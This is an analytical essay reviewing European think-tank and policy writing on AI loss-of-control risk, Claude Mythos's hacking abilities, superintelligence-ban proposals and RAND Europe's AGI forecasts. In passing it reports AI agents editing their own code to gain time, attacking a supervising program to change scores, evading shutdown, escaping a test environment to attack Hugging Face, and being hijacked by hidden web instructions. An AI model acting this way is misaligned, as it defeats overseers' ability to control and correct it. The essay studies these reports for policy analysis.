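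Jean-Marc Rickli and Tobias Knappe treated agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it pursues more complicated goals in more complicated surroundings, acts with less help, and adapts better. By this measure, a thermostat has almost none. They saw today's agents as still extensions of human will, because people set the broad goals and the machine works out the steps.

The paper acknowledges many risks. Agents inherit the invented facts and biases of the language models inside them, and one agent's error can spread through a network of others. The precedent is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacting to one another helped briefly wipe about $1 trillion off share values. Attackers can also turn an agent against its owner by hiding instructions on a web page. If an army relies on agents, its officers may have forgotten how to do the work by the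 time the agents fail.

Rickli and Knappe also took misalignment seriously. They cited an experiment in which a model doing scientific research under a time limit tried to edit its own code to get more time, and another in which an agent attacked the program supervising it to change its score. They used the term "rogue agents" for systems that do harm outside human control. Such a system might become hard to stop, they wrote, by modifying itself faster than people can audit the changes, then running many coordinated copies of itself and evading shutdown. Nobody at Chatham House's 2023 panel had described a mechanism in this much detail.

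This fits awkwardly with their earlier statement that people still set the goals. They also wrote that groups of agents could develop collective goals that differ from their developers' goals. If that happens, the comforting distinction between a tool and an actor no longer holds, but they did not revise it.

The paper discusses rogue agents in a passage on proliferation and malicious use, although an agent can go rogue without a malicious user. The word "catastrophic" appears in the passage on military escalation, which says that losing control of agents "in its most extreme form" might lead to biological hazards, or to disaster if someone connected agents to nuclear command systems. The paper calls the nuclear case speculative. It then describes war games in which language models, playing national leaders, tended to escalate and sometimes launched nuclear weapons. It is rightly cautious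 about these results, because the games were simple.

The conclusion does not mention the catastrophe and warns instead of risks to "societal and strategic stability". The executive summary says the dangers may threaten the "successful, effective, and sustainable implementation of agentic AI", which makes the worst outcome sound like a failed procurement. Most of the recommendations are for organisations that buy agents. Governments should set conditions in their contracts and keep people in charge of important decisions, and armies should hire testers to attack their own systems. Policymakers should agree on definitions, standardise tests and collect incident reports. These precautions are sensible, and common tests could catch some dangerous models, but they would do little to restrain a company training a model it had not yet sold.

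Rickli and Knappe adopted the warning in a few sentences but otherwise treated it as a question of military reliability and stability. Their director, Ambassador Thomas Greminger, went much further in August. He quoted the extinction statement in the *South China Morning Post* and argued that some AI threats were existential. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he wrote that scientists feared people might lose control of autonomous systems "altogether", and that an unrestrained race could have irreversible results.

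Greminger backed the Strategic Foresight Group's proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. Under the compact, governments would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together. He thought self-preservation might be enough to get Washington and Beijing to negotiate, as it had with nuclear weapons and the ozone layer.

Here the head of an institute adopts the warning, but in a newspaper article that leaves out the evidence his own staff had collected. He did not describe how people might lose control, or how either power would know that the other was keeping its promises. The research paper explains these mechanisms without the article's alarm, so a reader of either one alone would get a misleading idea of what people at GCSP thought.

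### Vienna's two races

In July 2026, the Austrian Institute for International Affairs published *The Great AI Game*, a paper produced with the country's defence ministry. Späth (2026) argued that there are two AI races. America and China are competing to build the best models, and the winner may gain lasting supremacy. All other countries are in a separate race in which second-best AI is good enough, and Späth argued that those trying to build their own frontier models are wasting money on a race they cannot win.

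Johannes Späth, a researcher at the institute, based this on the supply chain for advanced AI, which needs chips, energy, data, cloud services and skilled people. At several points one or two companies control the supply, and no country except the United States and China can secure all of it at any price. Späth therefore argued that smaller states should give up on full sovereignty and aim for "managed dependency", choosing whom to rely on, spreading the risk where they can and bargaining over the terms. This is a more pessimistic view than ECFR's, though Verdi had not sought full sovereignty either, only enough European technology to withstand blackmail.

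Smaller states can keep up for now because of what Späth called the rubber-band dynamic. Open models catch up with the leaders within months, so a country can have nearly the best AI without building it. He described this as "the great equalizer", but it also gives criminals and terrorists access. The short gap that reassures a defence ministry in Vienna therefore worries people who study misuse. None of his four key findings mentions this risk or loss of control.

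He came close to discussing loss of control when he described the battlefield. The Gospel system let the Israeli army produce about 100 targets a day in Gaza, where it had previously produced 50 per year. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven system, running on Anthropic's Claude, helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. In tests, 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting staff of 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The system is attractive because it replaces the large staff that could check that many targets in parallel.

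Späth concluded that the "human in the loop", the person who must approve each strike, is becoming an illusion. Ukraine says its drones attack only after a person has confirmed the target. He expected armies to drop this step because it takes time, and noted that it is impossible once the enemy jams the radio link.

A jammed drone is literally out of human control, but only until it hits something, and its warhead limits the damage it can do. The reasoning that leads armies to accept such drones is more dangerous. British officials had warned before Bletchley that competition could push people into gradually giving up control. Späth described this happening in a real war, with figures, and treated it as a fact of modern combat that Austria must adapt to.

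His account of the two races also leaves out the possibility that the leader in the first race loses control of its model. This matters a good deal to small countries, because the damage would not stop at the borders of the two competitors. Austria would be exposed to it even if it chose not to build frontier AI.

### Mythos and the cyber experts

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company judged that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* explains that Anthropic gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first.

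*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, from BISI, a small British institute, reports outside tests by the AI Security Institute that supported the company's claims. Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network takeover, and it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. The AI Security Institute cautioned that its tests showed only that Mythos could break into poorly protected systems, and it still planned to test the model on networks with active defenders.

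For cyber specialists this was a frightening version of a problem they already had. Someone finds a flaw in a program and tells the vendor, the vendor writes a repair, and customers install it, often late. An attacker tries to find the flaw first or to strike before customers install the repair. Mythos made finding flaws much faster and cheaper but left the other steps unchanged. The specialists knew whom to contact and what to recommend. They also had a clear standard of evidence, since an attack on a program either works or it doesn't. They could therefore respond without taking a view on machine intelligence or extinction.

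The AI Security Institute's advice to organisations was ordinary: to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs. BISI pointed out that the bottleneck was moving from finding flaws to fixing them.

Government agencies and technology specialists responded within days. By 11 April Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, was in contact with Anthropic and expected the threat to the country to change significantly, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, published a collection of expert views on 14 April. Sven Herpig of interface, a Berlin technology-policy institute, said he had expected such a model but was surprised it came so soon. In interviews quoted in interface's *Claude Mythos' impact on Cybersecurity*, he said defenders had the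 advantage while they alone had access, and might lose it once the model was public. If open models stay four to seven months behind, the gap the AI Security Institute found, that advantage would be gone by about November.

The foreign-policy institutes were slower. RUSI published Aybars Tuncdogan's commentary, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, on 6 May. Singh's IISS article on distillation followed a week later, and Paulus's sentence came in June. RUSI also has a taskforce on secure access to frontier AI. According to its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, participants at one event discussed how outsiders could test a model without making it easier to steal, and preferred to agree on a shared framework before choosing a regulatory approach.

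Schrolle's reading list is a small piece of evidence for how SWP sorted the subject. He put the Just Security article and the Turing Institute's collection under the cyber security of new technologies, although the list also has a heading for AI. This is natural, since he was choosing for cyber researchers, but a colleague who worked on nuclear strategy or China would have had no particular reason to open them.

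Access was the other familiar question. Mythos was not on sale in the EU, so the AI Act's obligations did not clearly apply to it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the European Commission was still working out which rules applied. When Washington barred foreigners from Mythos in June, commentators returned to dependence. The American Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the ban proved the United States could withhold AI from other countries at will, and predicts that some of them will turn to China.

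Some people drew larger conclusions. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, found that, after two weeks, there was broad agreement in the discussion about Europe that large-scale risks from AI had arrived and would get worse. Frederick Kempe, who runs the Atlantic Council in Washington, called Mythos a more consequential warning than the war with Iran. He wrote that wars are "familiar" and that governments have a playbook for them. Even his list of the dangers ahead omitted loss of control, though it included biological weapons, the concentration of power and mass unemployment.

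James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, also in Washington, took the opposite view. In *The Myths of Mythos*, he wrote that Mythos "does not create existential risk" and that no AI product does. He hoped the disruption would finally make people take cyber security seriously. He was right about Mythos, since breaking into banks and waterworks could be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival. But one model's hacking skills cannot establish his far broader claim about every AI product.

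Ritika Verma and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, two American researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, thought the cyber specialists were focusing on the wrong risk. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), they argued that policymakers should approach the model mainly as a question of loss of control. The two readings are compatible, because skill at breaking into computers is useful to criminals and is also one of the abilities an AI system would need to evade human supervision. Bengio and colleagues had judged a few months earlier that current systems lacked such abilities.

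Verma and Tkeshelashvili wrote this on 29 April. In the July incident at the AI Security Institute, installing security updates promptly would not have defended against Mythos 5, because the model was trying to insert a new flaw into someone else's software.

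## RUSI and the European Policy Centre after the Paris summit

RUSI's guest authors had written about loss of control over AI more than a year before Mythos appeared. They were responding to the Paris summit of February 2025, which had almost dropped the subject.

### Money and refusals in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron wanted the summit to cover work, culture and the public interest as well as safety, and to attract investors. He announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France. European companies and the European Commission then promised roughly €200 billion more, with €150 billion to come from 70 companies.

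Before the summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the British institute GovAI, argued that the credibility of the series depended on keeping the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. It called for progress reports on the companies' safety frameworks, the scientific review led by Bengio and the network of safety institutes. In Paris, the companies' frameworks were discussed in hotels around the city, and the organisers gave the review a back room. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, some side events focused on loss of human control, but they amounted to a separate summit. A British official complained in DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025) that the French had invited 1,000 people, 950 of them irrelevant to the problem. Bletchley's critics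 had made the opposite complaint, that Sunak's agenda was too narrow.

A commentary on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led initiative on digital trade, welcomed the change as "a leap forward", away from speculative risks and towards jobs and the public good. Paris was a fair test of Afina and Lewis's complaint about distraction, because the organisers had removed catastrophic risk from the main programme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, found discussion of present harms "notably muted" too. Most of the attention went to investment.

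Sixty countries and organisations signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked countries with burdensome rules. A guest on the Just Security podcast recalled him saying that the future of AI would be won by building rather than by "hand wringing". Many people guessed that his government disliked the statement's language on diversity. *The Times* had reported that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental damage or the UN. If so, the Americans refused to sign even though they got most of what they wanted on existential risk, since the statement contained no substantial commitments on safety.

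Britain gave nearly the opposite explanation. The government said that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address harder questions of national security. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, also said that signing was not in the country's interest, a vague reason that could have included wanting to stay close to Washington. Chatham House devoted a podcast that week to whether the two countries were leaving Europe behind, treating their refusals to sign as a matter of alliances.

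### Ó hÉigeartaigh on AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, according to his RUSI profile. He wrote RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* as a guest. It must have appeared after 14 February 2025, because he used the AI Security Institute's new name.

He thought Bletchley had been unique in taking seriously, "at least implicitly", the idea that AI companies might succeed in building AGI. He did not define AGI, and came closest when he cited a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would be better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, possibly by 2026 and "almost certainly" by 2030. That description is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. He wrote that many experts thought AGI would pose catastrophic or even existential threats.

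Much of his evidence came from statements by company leaders, who had products to promote. He acknowledged this, and wrote that nobody had to treat their claims as "a proven roadmap". He also cited AI's surprisingly good recent results on tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning that researchers had designed to be hard for it. His other evidence was that investors, who can also be wrong, had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to American data centres in a few months.

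A security analyst would recognise his account of how disaster might come about. The most direct path to losing control of AGI, he wrote, is a race between the leading countries in which each neglects safety to stay ahead. He did not explain what the AI system would do once people had lost control of it. Still, he adopted the original warning and kept it in view to the end of the article. He quoted Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had said that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

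Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to steer the next summit, in India, back to Bletchley's agenda, because a meeting covering AI growth, extreme risk and social harm would set the supporters of each against one another and produce weak texts on all three. He wanted safety and security to have their own process, with fewer countries and more technical experts. Britain and the United States would begin by testing frontier models together before release, and could add allies later. A country on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, might help them agree on what the risks are. China and the United States could start with the risk that terrorists or criminals would use a powerful model to attack power grids or banks, since both governments have far more to lose from such attacks than the attackers do.

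He was right about India, as the New Delhi declaration showed. Events have given less support to his hope that Washington would accept a narrower subject more readily. The order that froze Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a national measure, and President Trump showed no wish for an international one. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

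### The "AI safety winter"

The second commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, was also by guest contributors, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet. Both worked for SaferAI, a French organisation that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Campos was its founder and chief executive, according to SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), a biography for a conference in Singapore, and Touzet was its head of policy, according to her RUSI profile. The title alludes to the "AI winters" of earlier decades, when disappointed funders abandoned AI research. Campos and Touzet feared the same would now happen to AI safety research, just as AI was improving quickly and its developers were warning of accidents and misuse.

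Campos and Touzet saw three grounds for hope. The side events in Paris showed that research on managing AI risk had made real progress in a year. The EU was drafting a code of practice for the makers of general-purpose AI, and von der Leyen had proposed a European research council for AI modelled on CERN. Finally, Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, which they read as a possible sign that it would defend what it had begun at Bletchley. They imagined Britain and the EU forming an "AI risk management bloc" and promoting themselves as the home of safe AI.

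The third ground is the weakest, since it depends on taking the British government's explanation at face value and ignoring the spokesperson's. The government's later conduct gives it more support. Britain kept funding its AI testing institute, and work in that part of the field did not collapse. A bloc would still have faced the problem that most of the leading AI companies are American. The EU can set conditions for companies that want to sell to Europeans, but neither it nor Britain can make an American company train its models more carefully.

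Campos and Touzet wanted a new forum if the summits could not be split into separate tracks for frontier risk and public benefits. Their precedent was the Geneva conference of 1955, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War exchanged technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power. They argued that talking about benefits brought the experts together and made it easier to discuss the dangers. Campos and Touzet were critics of the Paris summit, but their precedent supports Macron more than they allowed, because he had also invited rivals to discuss the benefits of a powerful technology. However, scientists were the main participants in Geneva, whereas the hundred or so behind the safety report were on the margins in Paris.

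### The European Policy Centre's plan for Europe

The European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels institute that studies EU policy, responded on 14 February, three days after the summit ended, with *The Paris Summit: Au Revoir, global AI Safety?* (Torchio 2025), written by its policy analyst Giulia Torchio and AI fellow Francesco Tasin. They called the lack of commitments on safety a real failure and the two refusals "a troubling crisis of multilateralism". Campos and Touzet had found hope in Britain's refusal, but Torchio and Tasin saw it only as further damage to multilateralism.

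Their strategy had three parts:

- **Ambition.** Europe should treat the new interest in growth as an opportunity. If America disregards the environmental and social costs of AI, Europe can attract talent and money by taking them seriously.
- **Partnership.** Europe should stay in the summit series, since Brazil, India and China had all acknowledged that AI carries risks.
- **Enforcement.** Europe should not weaken its laws because Vance and Elon Musk attack them.

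In their title, Torchio and Tasin regretted the loss of safety as the summits' purpose, but in the first part they welcomed the move from a "safety-only" approach to one that included growth. The third part is mostly about older disputes. Of the laws they named as worth defending, the Digital Services Act deals with online platforms and the General Data Protection Regulation with personal data, and neither was written with dangerous AI models in mind. The AI Act is more relevant. They noted that leading AI scientists thought laws like it insufficient, but they did not say what would be sufficient.

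They disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted safety moved out of the summits, and thought "determined engagement" in the series was still the best hope. After the New Delhi summit it is hard to agree with them, although a European government can attend the summits and do the serious work on safety elsewhere.

Torchio and Tasin never described the danger itself. They mentioned frontier models and existential risk when recounting what others had discussed or objected to, and by the end of the commentary they had restated the problem as one of Europe's standing in the world. Theirs is the only one of these pieces in which an institute's own staff respond to the Paris summit, so it is better evidence about the EPC than the two guest articles are about RUSI.

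### A former defence secretary's case for a ban

RUSI's next guest author, Des Browne, Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, went much further. He argued in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that governments should forbid anyone to build superintelligence. RUSI published the article in mid-June 2026, as he was retiring from the House of Lords.

Few people could speak to a defence audience with more authority than Browne. He is vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and co-founded and chairs the European Leadership Network, which had published Seifert and colleagues' reply to the nuclear sceptics. *Lord Des Browne*, the short biography on RUSI's website, also lists him as an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for the same ban he proposed. The article does not mention this affiliation, but should have. A reader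 who never opened the biography would take him for a retired minister who had reached his conclusion alone, though he may well have done so.

Browne began with his time in government, when he had thought nuclear war the most dangerous threat to humanity. He now thought superintelligent AI a threat of similar scale. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* opens with the same comparison. Afina and Lewis had asked whether AI could be inspected like uranium, but Browne was interested in what the dangers of nuclear war and AI have in common and where AI is worse.

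Browne's best argument draws on the Trinity test of July 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne wrote that AI scientists are telling governments "the opposite", that nobody has a technical means in sight for controlling AI more intelligent than people.

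This is a good point about the burden of proof, but "the opposite" is too strong. The opposite of a calculation that rules out disaster would be one that predicts it, and nobody has either for AI. Browne describes a company going ahead without having done the calculation, which seems to me reason enough to be alarmed without claiming more.

He also argued that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent". It cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, and he expected superintelligent AI to do all three. He added that the world had needed luck to get through eighty years even with weapons that cannot act on their own. He relied on the testimony of scientists such as Hinton and Bengio and of company leaders. He cited no experiments, although several were by then available from the British government's own institute.

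Browne wanted Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. In 2025 he and more than 800 other prominent people had signed a call for such a ban to last until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public consents to it.

### Enforcement and rivals

Browne described superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans in every domain. A court could do little to enforce a ban based on this definition, because developers train a general model and find out afterwards what it can do. A workable ban has to apply at an earlier stage, for example to training runs above a certain size or to the use of AI to design its own successors. Browne did not choose between such options. Surprisingly, given his years of work on disarmament, he also did not ask for inspectors with legal powers, though he noted that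 the AI Security Institute tests models only with the companies' consent.

A ban in Britain alone would have little effect. Google DeepMind, the main company it would affect, is based in London, but its American owner could move the work abroad. Browne knew that Britain could not solve the problem alone and valued the domestic ban mainly as a first step.

He answered the problem of rivals by arguing that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. If every government believed this, a ban on superintelligence would be easier to keep than a ban on nuclear weapons, because a country that secretly built an uncontrollable AI system would destroy itself along with its neighbours, rather than gain the advantage over them that a secret bomb would give it.

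But not all governments believe it. Some think superintelligence is far away, or that their own engineers would keep it under control. Trump has said of the AI race that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", which Greminger, the director of GCSP, quoted with dismay. Even governments that accepted the danger would want to get as close to the forbidden line as they could, since every improvement short of it brings money and military power. They would also suspect one another of crossing it. Counting chips and monitoring data centres would help with this, but Browne discussed neither.

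On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that supplies some of what the article lacks. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, it would require monitoring, restrict the steps that lead to superintelligence, and punish offenders with large fines or prison. It would also require the government to seek a global ban. The bill defines the forbidden systems as those that could seriously damage national security by getting around the human authorities or making them ineffective. This definition is more precise than Browne's wording, but a lawyer could argue that it already covers a model that is good enough at hacking.

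An American bill has the same problem. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed prison terms of up to 20 years, close to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to forbid. Better drafting could perhaps fix this, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much useful AI to give up for a margin of safety.

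### ControlAI and the British government

By the time Browne's article appeared, ControlAI had been lobbying Parliament for more than a year. It advertised to the public and sent unsolicited emails to politicians. Alfour (2026) wrote in February, in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, that the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and that 112 supported its campaign. In January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had asked the government in the Lords about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and Hansard (2026) records him thanking ControlAI for its support.

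In a Fortune column published on 30 July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers backed a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as such a threat. Neither the government nor Parliament had done so. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, led the campaign through ControlAI and said she would count recognition, with "guardrails put in place", as part of success. She also wanted heavy investment in British AI because the country was completely reliant on American and Chinese models. She was therefore combining ECFR's argument about dependence with the warning about extinction.

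The column appeared soon after the kind of incident that Ó hÉigeartaigh had thought might change minds. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing had escaped its secure area and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Ahmed, it had reportedly been out for a week before OpenAI noticed. Berger complained about how far she had to scroll to find the news.

In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They wanted "a coalition of the willing", much as Browne had. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. A sceptical writer at UnHerd (2026) pointed out that ControlAI had drafted the bill, and that humanity had survived plagues, ice ages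 and nuclear bombs. That record offers some reassurance about natural disasters, but little about an opponent that can plan.

One small organisation, which Browne advises, helped with the Lords debate, the July campaign and the bill, so they should not be counted as separate signs that Westminster was growing worried. The lawmakers could still judge the argument for themselves, and people such as Butler do not sign letters carelessly.

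Burnham's own warning drew on a different source, a letter by the AI Security Institute. On 30 November he read from it to a committee of MPs and told them that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the institute wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". The institute also judged that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

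The prime minister accepted that the danger was real but rejected the ban. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will sign in 2027 during Britain's presidency. Under it, people would have to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would have to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work, and countries would have to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before passing a domestic AI law, which reverses Browne's order. Either order is difficult because Britain needs America and China, as Krasodomski pointed out a few days later in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026).

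### Guests and staff at RUSI

In about sixteen months, RUSI published three articles that adopted the warning, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, by Campos and Touzet, and by Browne. Its editors thought the argument was worth publishing each time, and ECFR did not publish the argument as often. But the articles don't show that RUSI itself adopted the warning, because it invites anyone to pitch a commentary and all four authors came from organisations that already worked on extreme AI risk or campaigned about it.

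RUSI's staff were working on subjects other than catastrophic risk. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security*, RUSI's description of its research, begins with how states can gain a strategic advantage from AI, then covers choosing targets, detecting insider threats, and AI's effects on finance and climate. It warns of malicious use and "unintended consequences", but mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. The experts it names study cyber security, terrorism and military science. RUSI's taskforce on secure access to frontier models comes closer to the subject, since outside testing is one way to find a dangerous system early, but access to a model is a much narrower question than whether anyone should build it.

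RUSI also employs people who study money laundering and how governments can stop it. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require that kind of knowledge, because someone would have to trace the chips, shell companies and payments behind a secret data centre. Browne's article doesn't cover this, and RUSI could have asked one of its financial-crime researchers to write a follow-up.

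## The RAND Europe report on preparing for AGI

At RUSI, mostly guest authors wrote about the warning, but RAND Europe's own researchers wrote about AGI at length. RAND Europe, which has offices in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands, is the European arm of RAND, an American non-profit that helped develop nuclear strategy and game theory. A study it published in 2024 covers AGI in one row of a table, but a year later it published a 102-page report on what AGI would mean for Europe.

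### One row in a defence planner's table

In March 2024 Britain's defence and foreign ministries asked RAND Europe how military AI might affect national strategy. Black, Eken and colleagues had four weeks to research and write *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024), which they based on about 200 publications and on interviews with more than 50 officials and experts. They picked ten priority issues and rated the potential impact of each as "significant", "severe" or "catastrophic". A significant issue could put a country at a disadvantage in hostile activity short of war, a severe one could do so in a conventional war, and a catastrophic one could lead to a catastrophe or an existential threat.

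Most of the ten rows cover ordinary business for a defence ministry, such as deepfakes, military productivity and nuclear deterrence. The last is "Prospects for AGI and non-alignment". "Non-alignment" here means misalignment, not the diplomatic practice of staying out of rival blocs. In the text, Black and colleagues counted the "potential catastrophic safety and security risks" of AGI among the most pressing issues they had found.

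The format is useful because an official who would never read an essay on extinction can see AGI listed next to deepfakes and has to compare the two. But the first two headings measure how far Britain might fall behind an enemy, while the third measures damage to anyone.

The row also combines two dangers that call for opposite responses. One is that a rival gets AGI first and uses it to design weapons or break into networks. Britain would lose in that case, and developing AGI sooner would help prevent it. The other danger is that the system's goals do not match human ones, which would be a loss for everyone, and hurrying makes that more likely. Planners cannot tell from the rating alone which danger to prepare for.

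For this row, Black and colleagues wanted Britain to help cut through the "hype and debate" about AGI's real risks, seek common rules for safe research, test models for weaknesses by attacking them, and work on AI safety globally rather than nationally. Their measures for speeding up British military AI and holding back adversaries do not mention AGI. Black and colleagues apparently saw AGI as a danger that Britain shared with its rivals, even though two of their three headings compare Britain with an enemy. Their verification measures do not mention AGI either, so the study proposes common rules without a way to check whether anyone follows them.

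RAND Europe's researchers gave no likelihoods, because they thought the uncertainty about AI was too great for risk analysts' usual method of multiplying an event's probability by its impact. They preferred methods for finding the policies a government would regret least across many plausible futures. They also wanted AI to have a larger place in national risk registers, and pointed out that no single department's remit covered preparing a country for shocks such as AGI.

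Black and colleagues called the debate over catastrophe "important but potentially distracting". They worried that it drew attention away from more mundane uses of military AI, such as logistics. But they described the choice between existential and nearer-term risks as a "false dichotomy", because large governments and technology companies have the resources to work on both.

### How near AGI might be

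*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from December 2025, is a joint paper by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels institute that studies emerging technologies. Its eleven contributors also included researchers at MIT, Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which gave it more technical expertise than most European foreign-policy papers on AI. James Black reviewed the paper.

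Negele and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at "most economically useful cognitive work". A system could meet this definition without being able to do physical tasks. They compared it with three other milestones that people call AGI: AI that can do AI research, AI that can do the thinking part of science in general, and AI that can do all work, including physical work. They expected progress to be fastest where a computer can easily check the results, so AI might learn to do AI research first and manual work last. A government that waits until AI meets the full definition may therefore find that AI has already been developing new AI systems for some time.

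To estimate a date, they began with other people's forecasts, which were far apart:

- **AI researchers.** In a 2023 survey, the median respondent gave roughly a 25% chance of human-level AI by the early 2030s and 50% by the 2040s.
- **Metaculus, a forecasting website.** In 2020 its users expected AGI in about 50 years. By late 2024 they saw an even chance of it by 2031.
- **Mathematical models.** A 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI combined several and got a median between 2080 and 2090.
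- **Individual judgement.** The same review also combined forecasts that people had made without a formal model, and got a median in the mid-2040s.

The RAND Europe report then examined whether a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress before AGI. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Together, these made training about 15 times more effective every year. Some experts were confident that before 2030 developers would train a model with 1,000 times more computing power than the largest 2025 model. At fivefold annual growth, that would take a little over four years.

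Negele and colleagues found possible causes of a slowdown, such as electricity supply and nervous investors, but nothing that would clearly prevent AGI. They judged that it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, with a "non-trivial chance" of it coming sooner. This range is a judgement rather than the result of a formula, and the two kinds of evidence behind it overlap, because forecasters watch the same trends in computing and test results that the report uses. They drew a modest conclusion from it, that AGI is plausible enough, soon enough, for European governments to plan for it.

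The paper covers publications up to November 2025, and events since then point towards the early end of the range or before it. Its contributors thought progress would speed up most if AI took over AI research. Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues' scenario *Europe 2031*, whose opening chapters retell real events, describes programmers in San Francisco leaving whole software projects to AI agents by early 2026. By the time of the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham, AI companies were also using AI to build their next models.

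Nearly all revisions to the older forecasts have moved AGI closer. Forecasters who keep correcting in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly, so a range based on forecasts from 2022 to 2025 is likely to be somewhat late. Some of the boldest predictions have been too early, however, such as the one Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted at RUSI that AI might surpass all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2026. Ministers can still use 2030 to 2040 as a planning range, but they would be unwise to assume that nothing needs to be ready before 2030.

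### Growth, war and loss of control

The report's economic argument is that a shortage of workers limits how fast an ordinary economy can grow, but a company with AGI could add digital workers for as long as it could get chips and electricity. Countries that owned such systems might grow faster than the rest and decide who else could use them. Negele and colleagues called these countries AGI-makers and the others AGI-takers. They also reported that economists disagree widely about how much AI will increase growth. Daron Acemoglu of MIT predicts that it will add a total of 1.1 to 1.6% to GDP over ten years, while others expect growth well above 10% every year.

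A richer country can buy more weapons, and AGI might also change how armies fight. It could direct swarms of cheap machines, making numbers matter more than quality, or send out so many decoys that an enemy could not find the real targets. Some writers expect automated research to produce weapons so good that the first country to have them would win easily, as the American-led coalition did against Iraq in 1991. Critics reply that the Iraqi army was also badly trained, badly led and isolated. Negele and colleagues noted that wonder weapons are historically rare and did not treat either an economic or a military upheaval as inevitable.

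Fear of such an upheaval could do damage even if the upheaval never happened. A government that expects a rival to gain a permanent lead may rush its own project and skip safety tests. It may also sabotage the rival's data centres or, in the extreme case, start a war. Some American strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does. Critics answer that disabling a rival's AGI project would be very hard and that the attempt could make a crisis worse.

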